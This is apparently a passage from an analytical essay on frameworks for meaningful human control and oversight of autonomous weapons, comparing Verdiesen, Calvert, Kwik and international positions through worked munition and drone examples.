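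A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose an officer who knows the Harpy thoroughly sends it to search for radars, and it dives on one that the enemy has moved beside a hospital. This meets the tracing condition, because the officer understood the weapon and can fairly be asked why it was in the air for so long. It doesn't meet the tracking condition, because the Harpy reacts to the radar's signal but can't react to the hospital, which was the most important reason not to attack.

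Suppose another munition has a camera and reliably turns away from hospitals. The army bought it abroad and gave the crew a one-page manual, and even the developers can't explain why the software recognises hospitals so well. This munition tracks the right reason, but nobody understands it well enough to predict when it will stop doing so. If it fails, an investigator will find that none of the many people involved had the understanding that tracing requires.

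Neither condition requires anyone to watch a screen during the attack. In later work, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci ordered human reasons by how close they are to a machine's behaviour. For example, a driver's reason for braking now is much closer to what the car does than society's reason for wanting safe roads is. Companies and states can therefore share control of a machine.

Tracing is easier to check than tracking, because an inspector can test whether the officer understands how the weapon works. To check tracking, the inspector would need a list of every reason the weapon should respond to, and the presence of a hospital is only one of them. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture in a framework and leaves the relevant reasons to be defined for each system.

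### Three layers and three periods

Verdiesen approaches the problem by asking where control takes place. The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a grid with three layers, adapted from a model of cyberspace. The technical layer is the weapon, the socio-technical layer is the people working with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has a block for the time before, during and after deployment, which makes nine. Verdiesen filled them with the instruments the Dutch armed forces already use:

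| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The targeting process | An evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | A forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | A report on each use of a weapon, sent to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | The control status set for the weapon | Guidance in flight, which most weapons lack after launch | An assessment of the damage |

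The grid shows two gaps, both in the middle column. First, no independent institution oversees a weapon's use as it happens. The targeting process fills that block, but the armed forces run it themselves, and courts and parliament become involved only afterwards. Second, when the weapon is autonomous, people still set its goal, but nobody controls the particular actions it takes to reach that goal.

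F-16 raids lack independent oversight just as Harpy flights do, so autonomy didn't create the problem. Such oversight would also be hard to introduce, because few armies would let outsiders watch an operation live. The gap in human control depends partly on how an autonomous weapon is defined. Verdiesen adopts a Dutch advisory council's definition, under which nobody can stop the weapon's attack once it has been launched. A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun can stop it if there is time. Verdiesen acknowledges that people may be able to intervene in less autonomous weapons, but considers it an open question how well they could do so at machine speed.

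In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British government's defence laboratory call this perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature. They add examples, such as checks on training data before deployment and analysis of critical incidents afterwards. For governance during deployment they list military doctrine, rules of engagement, command structures and legal advice to commanders. All of these are internal to the armed forces, so their version doesn't fill the gap either. They also put rules of engagement in a different block than Verdiesen does, so the grid is more useful as a reminder of where to look for control than as a way of classifying it.

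### Oversight or control?

Verdiesen prefers "oversight" to "control" for three reasons. First, engineers, officers and political scientists use "control" in different senses. Second, "control" in its usual engineering and military senses means being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody can do once a weapon of the kind Verdiesen defines is in the air. Third, the literature on meaningful human control contains no consistent concept that an army could apply. Oversight adds the institutions that can demand an explanation. It rests on an idea of accountability that Verdiesen takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which is that people must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

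A review held after an attack can't prevent it. If a weapon hits a school bus, a committee can later establish why, but the children are already dead. Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that the framework also covers the time before deployment, and that commanders who expect to explain themselves will take more care. But the measures that would have saved the bus, such as a smaller search area, are what most people in this debate already call control. The prospect of a review also influences only people who can still choose differently.

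*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in when decisions are made. People who decide in advance have time to think, but they know less about the situation than they could at the moment of attack, when there may be no time to consider it. A review after the attack can draw on the most information, but only to improve future attacks. Weapons also differ in how much is decided beforehand. A guided torpedo carries out a decision made when it left the ship. A naval mine that waits for a certain engine sound leaves more undecided, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more. The paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

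Calvert accepts Verdiesen's layers but not the claim that they go beyond meaningful human control. Calvert argues that Verdiesen's criticism applies to a narrow version of the concept, with one operator and one machine, and that later work has extended the concept to designers, regulators and society. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Santoni de Sio, who helped write the philosophical account, also supervised Verdiesen's dissertation and co-wrote an earlier paper on the oversight framework.

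The choice between "control" and "oversight" still matters in practice, because an army that can investigate a weapon's attacks but not influence them has some oversight and could use that word to make this sound sufficient. It would be clearer to use "control" for what people can still change before or during an attack, and "oversight" for the wider arrangements that include reviewing the attack afterwards.

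### From a value to an observation

Verdiesen turns values into checks using the Glass Box, a method that Andrea Aler Tubella and three colleagues published in 2019. People first translate values into norms and norms into requirements (the interpretation stage), then test whether the system meets those requirements (the observation stage). Verdiesen adds a review, whose findings inform the next interpretation.

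The example is an unarmed drone that surveys an area before soldiers enter it. It has three norms: it must not cross a restricted operating zone, it must avoid an area where the enemy could interfere with its electronics, and it must stay inside its area of operation. The steps for the restricted zone are as follows (Verdiesen starts with the norm, so the value and the hospital are only illustrations):

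1. **Value.** The planners want to protect the safety of patients and crews at a hospital where rescue helicopters land.
2. **Norm.** The drone must not cross the restricted zone around the hospital.
3. **Requirement.** The drone must be able to plot its route by GPS, and the planners must supply the coordinates of the zone.
4. **Observation.** After the flight, someone compares the drone's path with those coordinates.
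5. **Review.** If the drone crossed the zone, the debriefing report records it, and the planners can change the norm or the requirement before the next flight.

Each step depends on a judgement that, in this setting, meeting the concrete rule "counts as" meeting the more abstract one. Staying out of the zone counts as protecting the helicopters only if the zone is in the right place. If the hospital has since opened a second landing pad outside it, the drone can pass the test and still endanger a crew. The people who translate the values into rules therefore have to redo the work whenever the setting changes. Verdiesen considers this a strength, because it forces the organisation to think about each new deployment.

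The method treats the drone as a black box and tests only what people can observe from outside, because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the officers checking the drone may not be able to read the code anyway. Requirements can also apply to people, such as a rule that someone must approve the flight. Some checks take seconds but others need a long analysis, so an army may have to do the slow ones at random intervals or choose a requirement that is easier to test.

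In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) first applied the method to surveillance drones. They simulated the procedure with Coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to the next when a condition is met. Before take-off, the process checks for a map, suitable weather and the boundaries that the three norms refer to. If the map is missing, someone must request one, and if the weather is bad, the planners must replan the mission. The process then calculates a route, which needs approval. After landing, evaluators check the norms and the route side by side and record every deviation.

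The simulation shows that the steps fit together, but it did not involve a real drone. Verdiesen and colleagues say the framework can "guarantee" human oversight, which is too strong a claim for what they built. They assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone in flight, so the simulated process includes no monitoring or intervention between take-off and landing. Verdiesen had introduced the Glass Box to fill the two gaps in the middle column of the grid, but this example fills neither.

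The observation can also be incomplete or false. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second and records its position every ten seconds. It covers 300 metres between records, so it could cut across the corner of a restricted zone without the records showing it. If it strays into the area of electronic interference, false GPS signals could make the recorded path look correct. A usable criterion therefore also has to specify how often the drone records its position and which independent source, such as a radar track, can confirm it.

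### When 97 per cent passes a 99 per cent test

Verdiesen illustrates the review with option D from the expert panel's scenario, in which the drone automatically attacks three people whom it has identified with 99 per cent confidence. Afterwards, the defence ministry examines the data and finds that the software was 97 per cent confident about one person and 100 per cent confident about each of the others:

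$$\frac{97 + 100 + 100}{3} = 99$$

The group passed the test, although one of the three identifications fell below the threshold. An outside auditing committee finds that this happened because the software compared the group's average with the threshold. The people who set the norm presumably wanted each person the drone attacked to be identified with enough certainty, but whoever wrote the requirement applied the threshold to the group as a whole.

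The error gets worse as the group grows. If the software is 100 per cent confident about everyone else, its confidence about the last person can be as low as 97 per cent in a group of three, 90 in a group of ten and 50 in a group of fifty, and the average will still reach 99.

The review corrects the criterion by applying it to the lowest score instead of the average:

$$\min(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n) \geq 99$$

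Here each $c$ is the software's confidence about one person, in per cent. With scores of 97, 100 and 100, the drone would no longer be allowed to attack automatically. In Verdiesen's account, the manufacturer then changes the software, and a weapons review committee assesses the modified drone before anyone uses it again. Verdiesen organises this feedback under five headings (purpose, people, process, tools and environment), taken from a framework based on World Bank practice in collecting citizens' views. "People" is probably the most useful heading, because a finding has no effect unless someone is responsible for acting on it.

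Both philosophical conditions help explain the fault. The drone failed to track the reason for the threshold, which was to be sure about each person. Tracing probably failed too. A programmer may have known that the software took an average, and the commander may have known what the threshold was for, but it seems nobody knew both.

The corrected rule may still be the wrong one. Even with 99 per cent certainty about each member of a group, the chance of at least one mistake grows with the size of the group, so an army that wants to be 99 per cent sure of making no mistakes needs a stricter rule for large groups. The auditors can't work out by arithmetic which rule is right, and would have to ask the people who chose the norm what they were trying to protect.

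The example also illustrates the objection to oversight. If the drone killed the wrong person, which a score of 97 per cent does not prove, the review came too late. The army could have found the fault earlier by testing whether the software would approve an attack on an imaginary group with these three scores. The auditors could find it only because the drone had kept the individual scores. If it had saved only the average, the record would have shown a pass. A requirement to store each score would therefore be as important as the threshold.

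### The untested links

Verdiesen discussed the oversight framework with academic, military and industry experts and improved it in response, but did not validate it in a structured study. No one formally evaluated the simulation either. Verdiesen suggests evaluating it either with software that works through every state the process can reach or with a panel of drone experts who compare it with real missions.

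A more serious limitation is that the research has not taken any one system all the way from the values of a mixed group to a requirement, a test and a correction. The expert panel discussed an armed drone and identified values, but nobody translated those values into norms. The surveillance drone's three norms came from existing rules of the Dutch defence ministry. Verdiesen left weapons out of that example because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on them. The confidence example is hypothetical. Verdiesen is convinced that the whole process is possible but says that how far it can go still needs research.

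Some values are probably easier to turn into checkable criteria than others. For predictability, the norm could be that the drone must follow its planned route, and the requirement that it never deviate by more than 50 metres. An inspector could check this by comparing the planned and actual routes after landing. Proportionality is much harder. The norm might be that a person must judge proportionality before each attack, and the requirement that the commander record the time, the information available and the reasons. An inspector could use this record to check that someone had made a judgement, but would need more evidence to tell whether it was a good one.

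### Nine principles from three fields

Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, looked for principles that would apply to any autonomous system. The 2025 study reviews work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, and compares meaningful human control with five related concepts, including Verdiesen's framework. Six experts advised on which concepts to include. Calvert then combined the results into nine principles. In the table, a question about a loitering munition illustrates each one:

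| Principle | What an army might ask |
|---|---|
| Separate close from distant influence | Who can affect the munition in flight, and who only through its design or the rules? |
| Tracing | Who understands it and is able to act? |
| Tracking | Does it respond to reasons not to attack? |
| Look at the whole system | Have testers included the crew and the radio link? |
| Use the concept for both design and evaluation | Do the designers' conditions also apply to checks in service? |
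| Updating | After a mistake, who changes the software and who retrains the crew? |
| Involve a broad range of people | Who apart from the army and the manufacturer helped to set the requirements? |
| Define joint control | Which decisions belong to the crew and which to the machine? |
| Redundancy | What happens if the link or the operator fails? |

Calvert found nothing about redundancy in the existing theory of meaningful human control, so this criterion is an addition. It is one of the easiest to test, because an engineer can cut the radio link during a trial and see what the munition does. "Updating" covers deliberate changes, such as new software or training, as well as what people and machines learn from experience. Such learning raises a familiar problem for weapons, because it can continue after the legal review.

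To apply the principles, a designer first identifies the people and organisations around the machine, then works out how those close to it and those further away influence it, and finally examines tracing and tracking. Calvert would add the laws and risks of the particular field and have the people concerned check the result. A hospital might require a doctor to approve every diagnosis that software proposes, and have the software alert the doctor when its confidence is low.

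Calvert presents the framework as guidance and has not tested it on a real system. It is useful for noticing when an army has overlooked somebody, such as the people who train the crew. It sets no thresholds, so it could not have settled whether 99 per cent should apply to a person or a group. In automated driving, Calvert and colleagues have gone further and devised a score for tracing, based on how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Weapons would need their own score, because such measures depend heavily on the field.

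### Who fills in the numbers?

A NATO research group came closer to the wording an engineer needs by drafting sample requirements for each of six dimensions of human control, such as having time to decide and being able to predict the system's behaviour. Boardman and McNeish reproduce these requirements. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project must fill in and test, probably with real users in a simulator. A navy could measure how many seconds its crews need to recognise a civilian aircraft and stop the gun. It would still have to decide whether it is enough for nine crews out of ten to do this in the time allowed.

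Workshops can help with such decisions. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), by Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describes a two-part method they developed and tested on an app that advises people with a chronic lung disease. In the first part, participants discuss short stories about dilemmas the app could cause, and the researchers identify the values behind their comments. A two-hour pilot with three colleagues produced ten values, including patient autonomy, well-being and fairness.

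The second part makes the values specific. The researchers use published studies to break each value down into measurable "contributors". Pain, for example, contributes to well-being. In a workshop of two and a half hours, a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had the disease went through these steps:

1. Each person picked the contributors that mattered most, and the group agreed on three.
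2. They placed the three cards along an arrow on a board, with the distance between cards showing how much more important one was than another.
3. For each contributor, they put coloured chips on a five-point scale to show which advice was acceptable at which level: care at home, medication or contacting a professional.
4. They discussed how the contributors affect one another, and whether exceptional situations such as a pandemic would change the answers.

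The participants changed the researchers' list. They thought pain was less relevant to this disease and added shortness of breath on a blank card. They also refused to let a shortage of staff influence the advice. When two contributors pointed to different advice, the participants wanted the more cautious advice to prevail. The averaged confidence score broke this rule, because it let two high scores make up for a low one.

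The same board could be used for a weapon. One card might be the age of the latest image of a target area, and the chips might stand for "attack", "ask the commander" and "do not attack". Officers and lawyers could place the chips for an empty desert, then move them for a field beside a main road. This would produce time limits and a record of their reasons.

This is still only a possibility, because Ziegfeld and colleagues tested each part of the method with three health workers on a medical app. They don't yet know how to turn the results into a mathematical model, or how to combine the views of groups whose priorities conflict. The health workers all wanted the patient to get well, but a campaigner who rejects any automatic attack on people might mark every level of every scale "do not attack", and the method has no rule for what the other participants should do next.

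## Can one framework satisfy all the groups?

Researchers can also look for common ground in what the groups have already written, without convening them. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, probably made the most systematic attempt in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Kwik hypothesized that the many lists of criteria for human control seem contradictory but fit together when described in general enough terms.

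### Five elements from nine years of texts

Kwik collected texts that NGOs, international organisations, governments and individual authors published from 2013 to 2021. A text qualified if it stated or implied that some condition was necessary for human control or contributed to it. Kwik gave each text the same weight, whoever wrote it.

To sort these conditions, Kwik started with categories from Musco Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), which drew them from the definitions of nine governments, groups of states and other organisations. Kwik merged some and split others. For example, knowing the weapon and knowing its surroundings became two parts of one element. Kwik also searched for phrases such as "is a function of" and "would require", which writers use to claim that one condition leads to another.

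In a short demonstration, Kwik compares the requirements of the NGO Article 36, the ICRC and the lawyer Thilo Marauhn. All three want users to know enough about the weapon to foresee its effects. Marauhn's list does not include accountability, but Kwik sets this difference aside because the aim is to build on what the sources share. This approach may therefore overstate how much the sources agree.

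The result is a sequence of five elements, which Kwik describes from the point of view of the person who decides to use the weapon. The anti-radar munition from van Diggelen and colleagues' interviews, which searches for a preset signal for up to two hours and can't be recalled, makes a good test case. Suppose an officer wants to use it against a mobile air-defence radar in a valley:

1. **Awareness.** The officer finds out how the munition recognises the signal, who lives in the valley and what could go wrong between the two. The enemy might, for instance, put a decoy transmitter on the roof of a school.
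2. **Weaponeering.** This is a military term for choosing the means to produce an effect. The officer decides whether to use the munition at all.
3. **Context control.** The officer limits the search area and time, and may ask the air force to close the airspace to civilian aircraft.
4. **Prediction.** Knowing all this, the officer can estimate which transmitters the munition might hit.
5. **Accountability.** If it hits the school, an investigator can compare what the officer knew with what the officer chose to do.

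After the attack, the officer's staff assess the result and apply what they learn to the next one. The order matters because an officer who has never heard of decoys can't choose a sensible search area. Officers can also use one element to make up for gaps in another. For example, if they don't fully understand the software, they can restrict the munition to a smaller area.

Kwik argues that this sequence closes the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's choice of target. Kwik thinks the officer can be blamed, because awareness and prediction give the officer knowledge of what may happen, and the officer's choice of weapon and limits causes it. This is convincing if the officer was careless. But the officer may have checked everything a reasonable officer would check, and the munition may still hit the school. In that case nobody was reckless, and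 Kwik agrees with those who think it would be unfair to punish someone anyway. The sequence therefore narrows the gap but leaves it open for honest accidents, as happens with ordinary weapons.

In the published peer review of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, one referee called the article excellent but suspected that Kwik underestimates how opaque artificial intelligence can be. Kwik does say that commanders may have to reject a weapon they can't understand. The referee also found Kwik very reluctant to take sides in the few real controversies.

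### What a synthesis of texts leaves out

The most important omission is ethics. Musco Eklund listed ethical considerations and human dignity as a seventh element, but Kwik dropped it because it gives a reason for human control rather than a way of exercising it. That makes sense in a checklist for commanders, but it excludes the campaigners' main objection from the start, since an officer could complete all five steps and then use the weapon against a person.

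Kwik also leaves out human rights law and the stages of design, purchase and weapons review, while accepting that people make decisive judgements at those stages. Musco Eklund found that the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights adds requirements, such as national regulations and a test of whether force is absolutely necessary. Someone must also be able to tell which body of law applies, which may be hard for a soldier at a checkpoint in a partly pacified town.

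A review of texts also can't establish why a source leaves out an element. Kwik reports that sources which did not mention an element generally did not object to it, but their writers may have accepted it or never thought about it. Giving every source equal weight is a good way to collect ideas but a poor way to measure political agreement, because a sentence from a government that can block a treaty counts no more than a sentence from a journal article.

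The one open disagreement among the sources was over whether a person must keep a live link to the weapon to supervise it and intervene. Kwik includes the link as a possible part of context control and leaves the question open. Even classifying the sources was difficult, since Kwik cites the same article by Alan Schuller on both sides. Kwik also mentions a less hopeful explanation by the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who suggests that the parties may hold irreconcilable values, in which case rearranging their criteria will not help.

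### What each group would ask about the munition

The disagreements are easier to see if each group judges the same weapon. None of them has published a verdict on this munition, so the last column of the table contains inferences from their stated criteria.

| Group | What it would ask | Could the munition pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | Did reviewers approve it for a place like this? Would every strike it could make in two hours be lawful? | Yes over an empty desert, hardly over a town |
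| Officers | Who approved the search area, and how recent was the intelligence? | Yes, if planners set tight limits |
| Article 36 | Does anyone know why it is attacking this object? Can anyone intervene in time? | Probably not with a two-hour search |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Did a person choose this particular radar? | Only if the officer had already identified it |
| Stop Killer Robots | Does it target people? Can the user limit the area and time? | It avoids both proposed bans but may fail the general duty of human control |
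| ICRC | Is the target military by nature? Are there civilians nearby? Can someone supervise and intervene? | Not under its proposed treaty, but possibly under existing law |
| UNIDIR | How would the answers change if the valley were full of refugees? | UNIDIR gives no verdicts |
| Governments, under the September 2026 text | Did people use enough control and judgment to obey the law? | Probably, in a suitable area |

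The entry for Article 36 is the least certain. The group's original criteria, which the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* quotes, require a positive human action, and launching the munition meets that requirement. They also require information about why a specific object has been suggested as a target, but nobody receives this information about the object the munition finds. But Kwik lists a 2017 paper by Article 36 among the sources that leave the question of a live link open.

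Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, warns in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026) that a radar-hunting munition might strike a radar on a site that civilians also use.

The missing radio link and the long search cause most of the failures in the table. If engineers added a link, a patrol located the radar in an empty stretch of desert, and the officer limited the flight to ten minutes, every group could probably accept the attack. But the army bought the munition to find radars that keep moving, in places where the enemy jams radio links. If a patrol already knows where the radar is, an ordinary missile might do, so few armies may want to buy the version that satisfies every critic. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer gives the military value of autonomy as one reason states find regulation so difficult.

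### The same munition, sent after a person

Now suppose the army replaces the radar receiver with a camera, and the officer enters a photograph of an enemy commander. The munition still searches for two hours and nobody can recall it. The following answers are again inferences.

The military lawyers' answer changes the most. Gisel points out that a person, unlike the radar, may surrender or be wounded during the search. Limiting the search to an empty desert therefore no longer solves the problem. A lawyer who approved the radar version would probably reject this one almost everywhere.

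Stop Killer Robots treats the radar version of the munition as a doubtful case and the version that targets people as banned. The ICRC rejects both, but for different reasons. A radio link and a shorter flight could make the radar version acceptable, but no technical change would exempt the other from the proposed ban on targeting people. Amoroso and Tamburrini's position changes little, because they already wanted a person to choose the target. UNIDIR could use the same questions for both versions, and more participants would presumably demand human approval for the one that targets people.

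The September text apparently has no special rule for weapons that target people, so under the governments' test each state would again ask whether the attack complies with its own understanding of the law. A careful state might reach the same answer as the ICRC, but the text would not oblige a less careful one to do so. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* called on states to revisit a specific ban.

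### Is control before launch enough?

Kwik found that lawyers who had studied the same rules disagreed about whether control before launch is enough, so rereading the rules is unlikely to settle the question.

Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. Suppose an army flew 1,000 missions with a munition that has a radio link. Its operators called off 40 attacks, and investigators later found that 30 of those decisions were right. Without the link, the army would have carried out 30 more wrongful strikes and 10 more lawful ones. If operators had hardly ever noticed a problem in time, the link would be worth much less than its supporters believe. Armies that own recallable munitions could collect such figures, separately for attacks on radars, vehicles and people.

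The figures would not show how many wrongful strikes an army may accept to protect its own pilots. They would also not persuade someone who thinks a person should be involved in the decision to kill even if that person never changes the outcome.

### Does existing law suffice?

Governments that consider existing law sufficient do not all mean the same law. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the group adopted its report that the word "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It added that accepting the text did not mean recognising these duties as settled customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Two allies could therefore use the same weapon under different legal duties.

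To find out how much this matters, researchers could give the munition case to legal advisers from twenty states, ask each of them separately which limits the law requires, and publish the range of answers without names. If nearly all of them required a similar area and flight time, Austria would have much less reason to fear diverging national interpretations. If the flight times ranged from ten minutes to the full two hours, the claim that existing law is clear enough would be hard to defend. UNIDIR could adapt its scenarios for this study. UNODA records that UNIDIR used them in four workshops during the September session.

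However, such a comparison can only show what the law requires now. Someone may believe that the law is clear but permits too much. Sauer, for example, argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. The strategic part of this argument is a forecast that events could disprove, while the ethical part depends on how much weight a person gives to the ethical risks.

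### Is targeting people wrong however accurate the weapon is?

Opponents of weapons that target people use two kinds of argument, and only one depends on accuracy. If trials showed that a machine recognised surrender, wounds and civilian clothing more reliably than soldiers do, the ICRC's legal argument for the ban would weaken. The trials would have to include people who behave unpredictably, such as a frightened man who runs towards the weapon with his hands half raised. According to A News, the ICRC and the UN human rights office both predict that armed groups will acquire these weapons, which investigators could check by tracing captured ones.

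Reports from the battlefield are still hard to interpret. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* describes Russian drones in Ukraine that can strike without a human making the final decision. One hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. The report does not say whether anyone had approved that strike or whether people were the target. It is evidence that such weapons can kill civilians, but weapons aimed by soldiers can also do this.

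Even a perfect trial would not settle the argument from dignity, because that argument rests on values. It would still help if each group stated which kind of argument it relies on. A government that objects only to today's error rates might agree to a temporary ban with a review after ten years, while a campaigner who objects on grounds of dignity would want a permanent one.

### Can one standard fit every weapon?

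A single standard is unlikely to work, as two simple rules illustrate. If a person had to approve every target, a warship could not use its automatic gun against a missile seconds away. If a person had to set only the area and the time, the ship could defend itself, but the army could also send the munition after the enemy commander. Most participants in the debate want to allow the gun, and many want to forbid the munition, so neither rule would satisfy those who want both.

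Kwik's sequence suggests a compromise between a single standard and the varying levels of control that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. Every commander could answer the same five questions, but the acceptable limits would differ between a ship's gun and a munition over a town. Governments could probably agree on the questions more easily than on the limits.

Tests can help set limits by showing how error rates change with the area, the search time and the type of target. They don't establish which rule should apply to a weapon when states haven't agreed on its limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require close human control until states agree on an exception, while the American directive lets commanders judge what is appropriate. The choice between these approaches depends on whether one worries more about weapons killing the wrong people or about rules leaving soldiers undefended.

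### Who gets to choose the criteria?

A project at the University of Southern Denmark sought a larger and more international group than the small, mostly Western expert panels described earlier. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes how a team led by Ingvild Bode recruited 47 people from every continent except Antarctica. They included lawyers, current and former military personnel, engineers, academics and members of civil society. All spoke for themselves, not for their employers. They answered open questions in a survey and in interviews, and some discussed a draft in two workshops. The team grouped the answers into eight themes, including testing, training and the possibility of human intervention.

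The themes overlap a good deal with Kwik's elements. This is only weak confirmation, because the team started with a list of expected themes from the literature, although it says the list did not dictate the analysis. The team also did not publish how many participants came from each profession or region, because participants might disagree with how it labelled them. As a result, outsiders cannot check how balanced the group was.

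The project chose people for their expertise, so a farmer living under the munition's search area could take part only if they were also an expert. None of the studies behind these frameworks appears to have asked civilians in conflict zones which criteria they would set. The ICRC and NGOs speak up for these civilians and know a great deal about their situation, but that doesn't replace asking them. People in the valley might know that the school also serves as a clinic at weekends, or that the only road wide enough for a mobile radar runs past the market. An officer could use both facts to set a better time limit.

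Civilians might not side with the campaigners. People in a city under nightly attack may want interceptors that fire without waiting for human approval, and may care less about how an army treats enemy soldiers. Interviewing people during a war is dangerous, but researchers could speak to refugees, or to residents after the fighting ends.

Smaller states that publish little on the subject can hardly influence a review of publications. Musco Eklund's comparison included the United States, Russia, the European Union and Sweden, but the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, had only one entry, the same as Sweden. Kwik added many other texts, but the same limit applies. According to UNODA's list, Egypt and Turkey were the only governments that submitted their own working papers to the Group of Governmental Experts in 2026.

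Governments can also influence the talks by speaking, as Panama and Sri Lanka did. Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the consensus rule also protects small parties to the CCW, but not states outside the convention, which count only as observers. A veto is useful only to a delegation that understands what it is voting on. On the last day of the September session, the report was still unfinished, and the chair "stopped the clock" and called delegates back for 7:30 p.m. A diplomat without a military lawyer to consult would probably struggle to judge late changes that quickly.

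### Does shared wording reflect agreement?

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS opened with a warning that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. Diplomats could therefore accept a phrase provisionally in exchange for something elsewhere. Turkey and Norway both joined the consensus, but the final wording settles so little that they could still disagree about the munition. Turkey could read "control and human judgment" as allowing the launch if the attack complied with existing law, while Norway might object that nobody can recall the weapon.

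Some observers thought the change of wording was a loss. During the September session, two organisations held an event whose title referred to the "retreat from 'meaningful'". Kwik is less concerned and says that states could abandon the term "meaningful human control" as long as they kept the elements behind it. That is reasonable, but states can also keep a reassuring phrase and drop the elements. One way to check whether two governments agree is to ask both about the same munition, used in the same valley over the same two hours.

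### Do broader groups write better frameworks?

Broader groups add items to a list. The participants in the Danish project asked for continuing feedback between a system's users and its developers after deployment, which Kwik's sequence largely leaves out. Verdiesen's panel added the mental health of the troops. But a longer list is not necessarily better, and there seems to be no study showing that wider participation leads to safer weapons, fewer unlawful attacks or more consistent decisions. The case for including civilians and smaller states therefore rests mainly on fairness, because people who bear the risk of a weapon should have a say in how armies use it.

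Researchers could test the claim about quality by asking two groups to write criteria for the munition, one made up of military lawyers and the other mixed, including people who have lived under such weapons. Other experts would then apply both lists to past attacks without knowing who had written which. The better list would rule out more of the mistaken strikes and fewer of the lawful ones.
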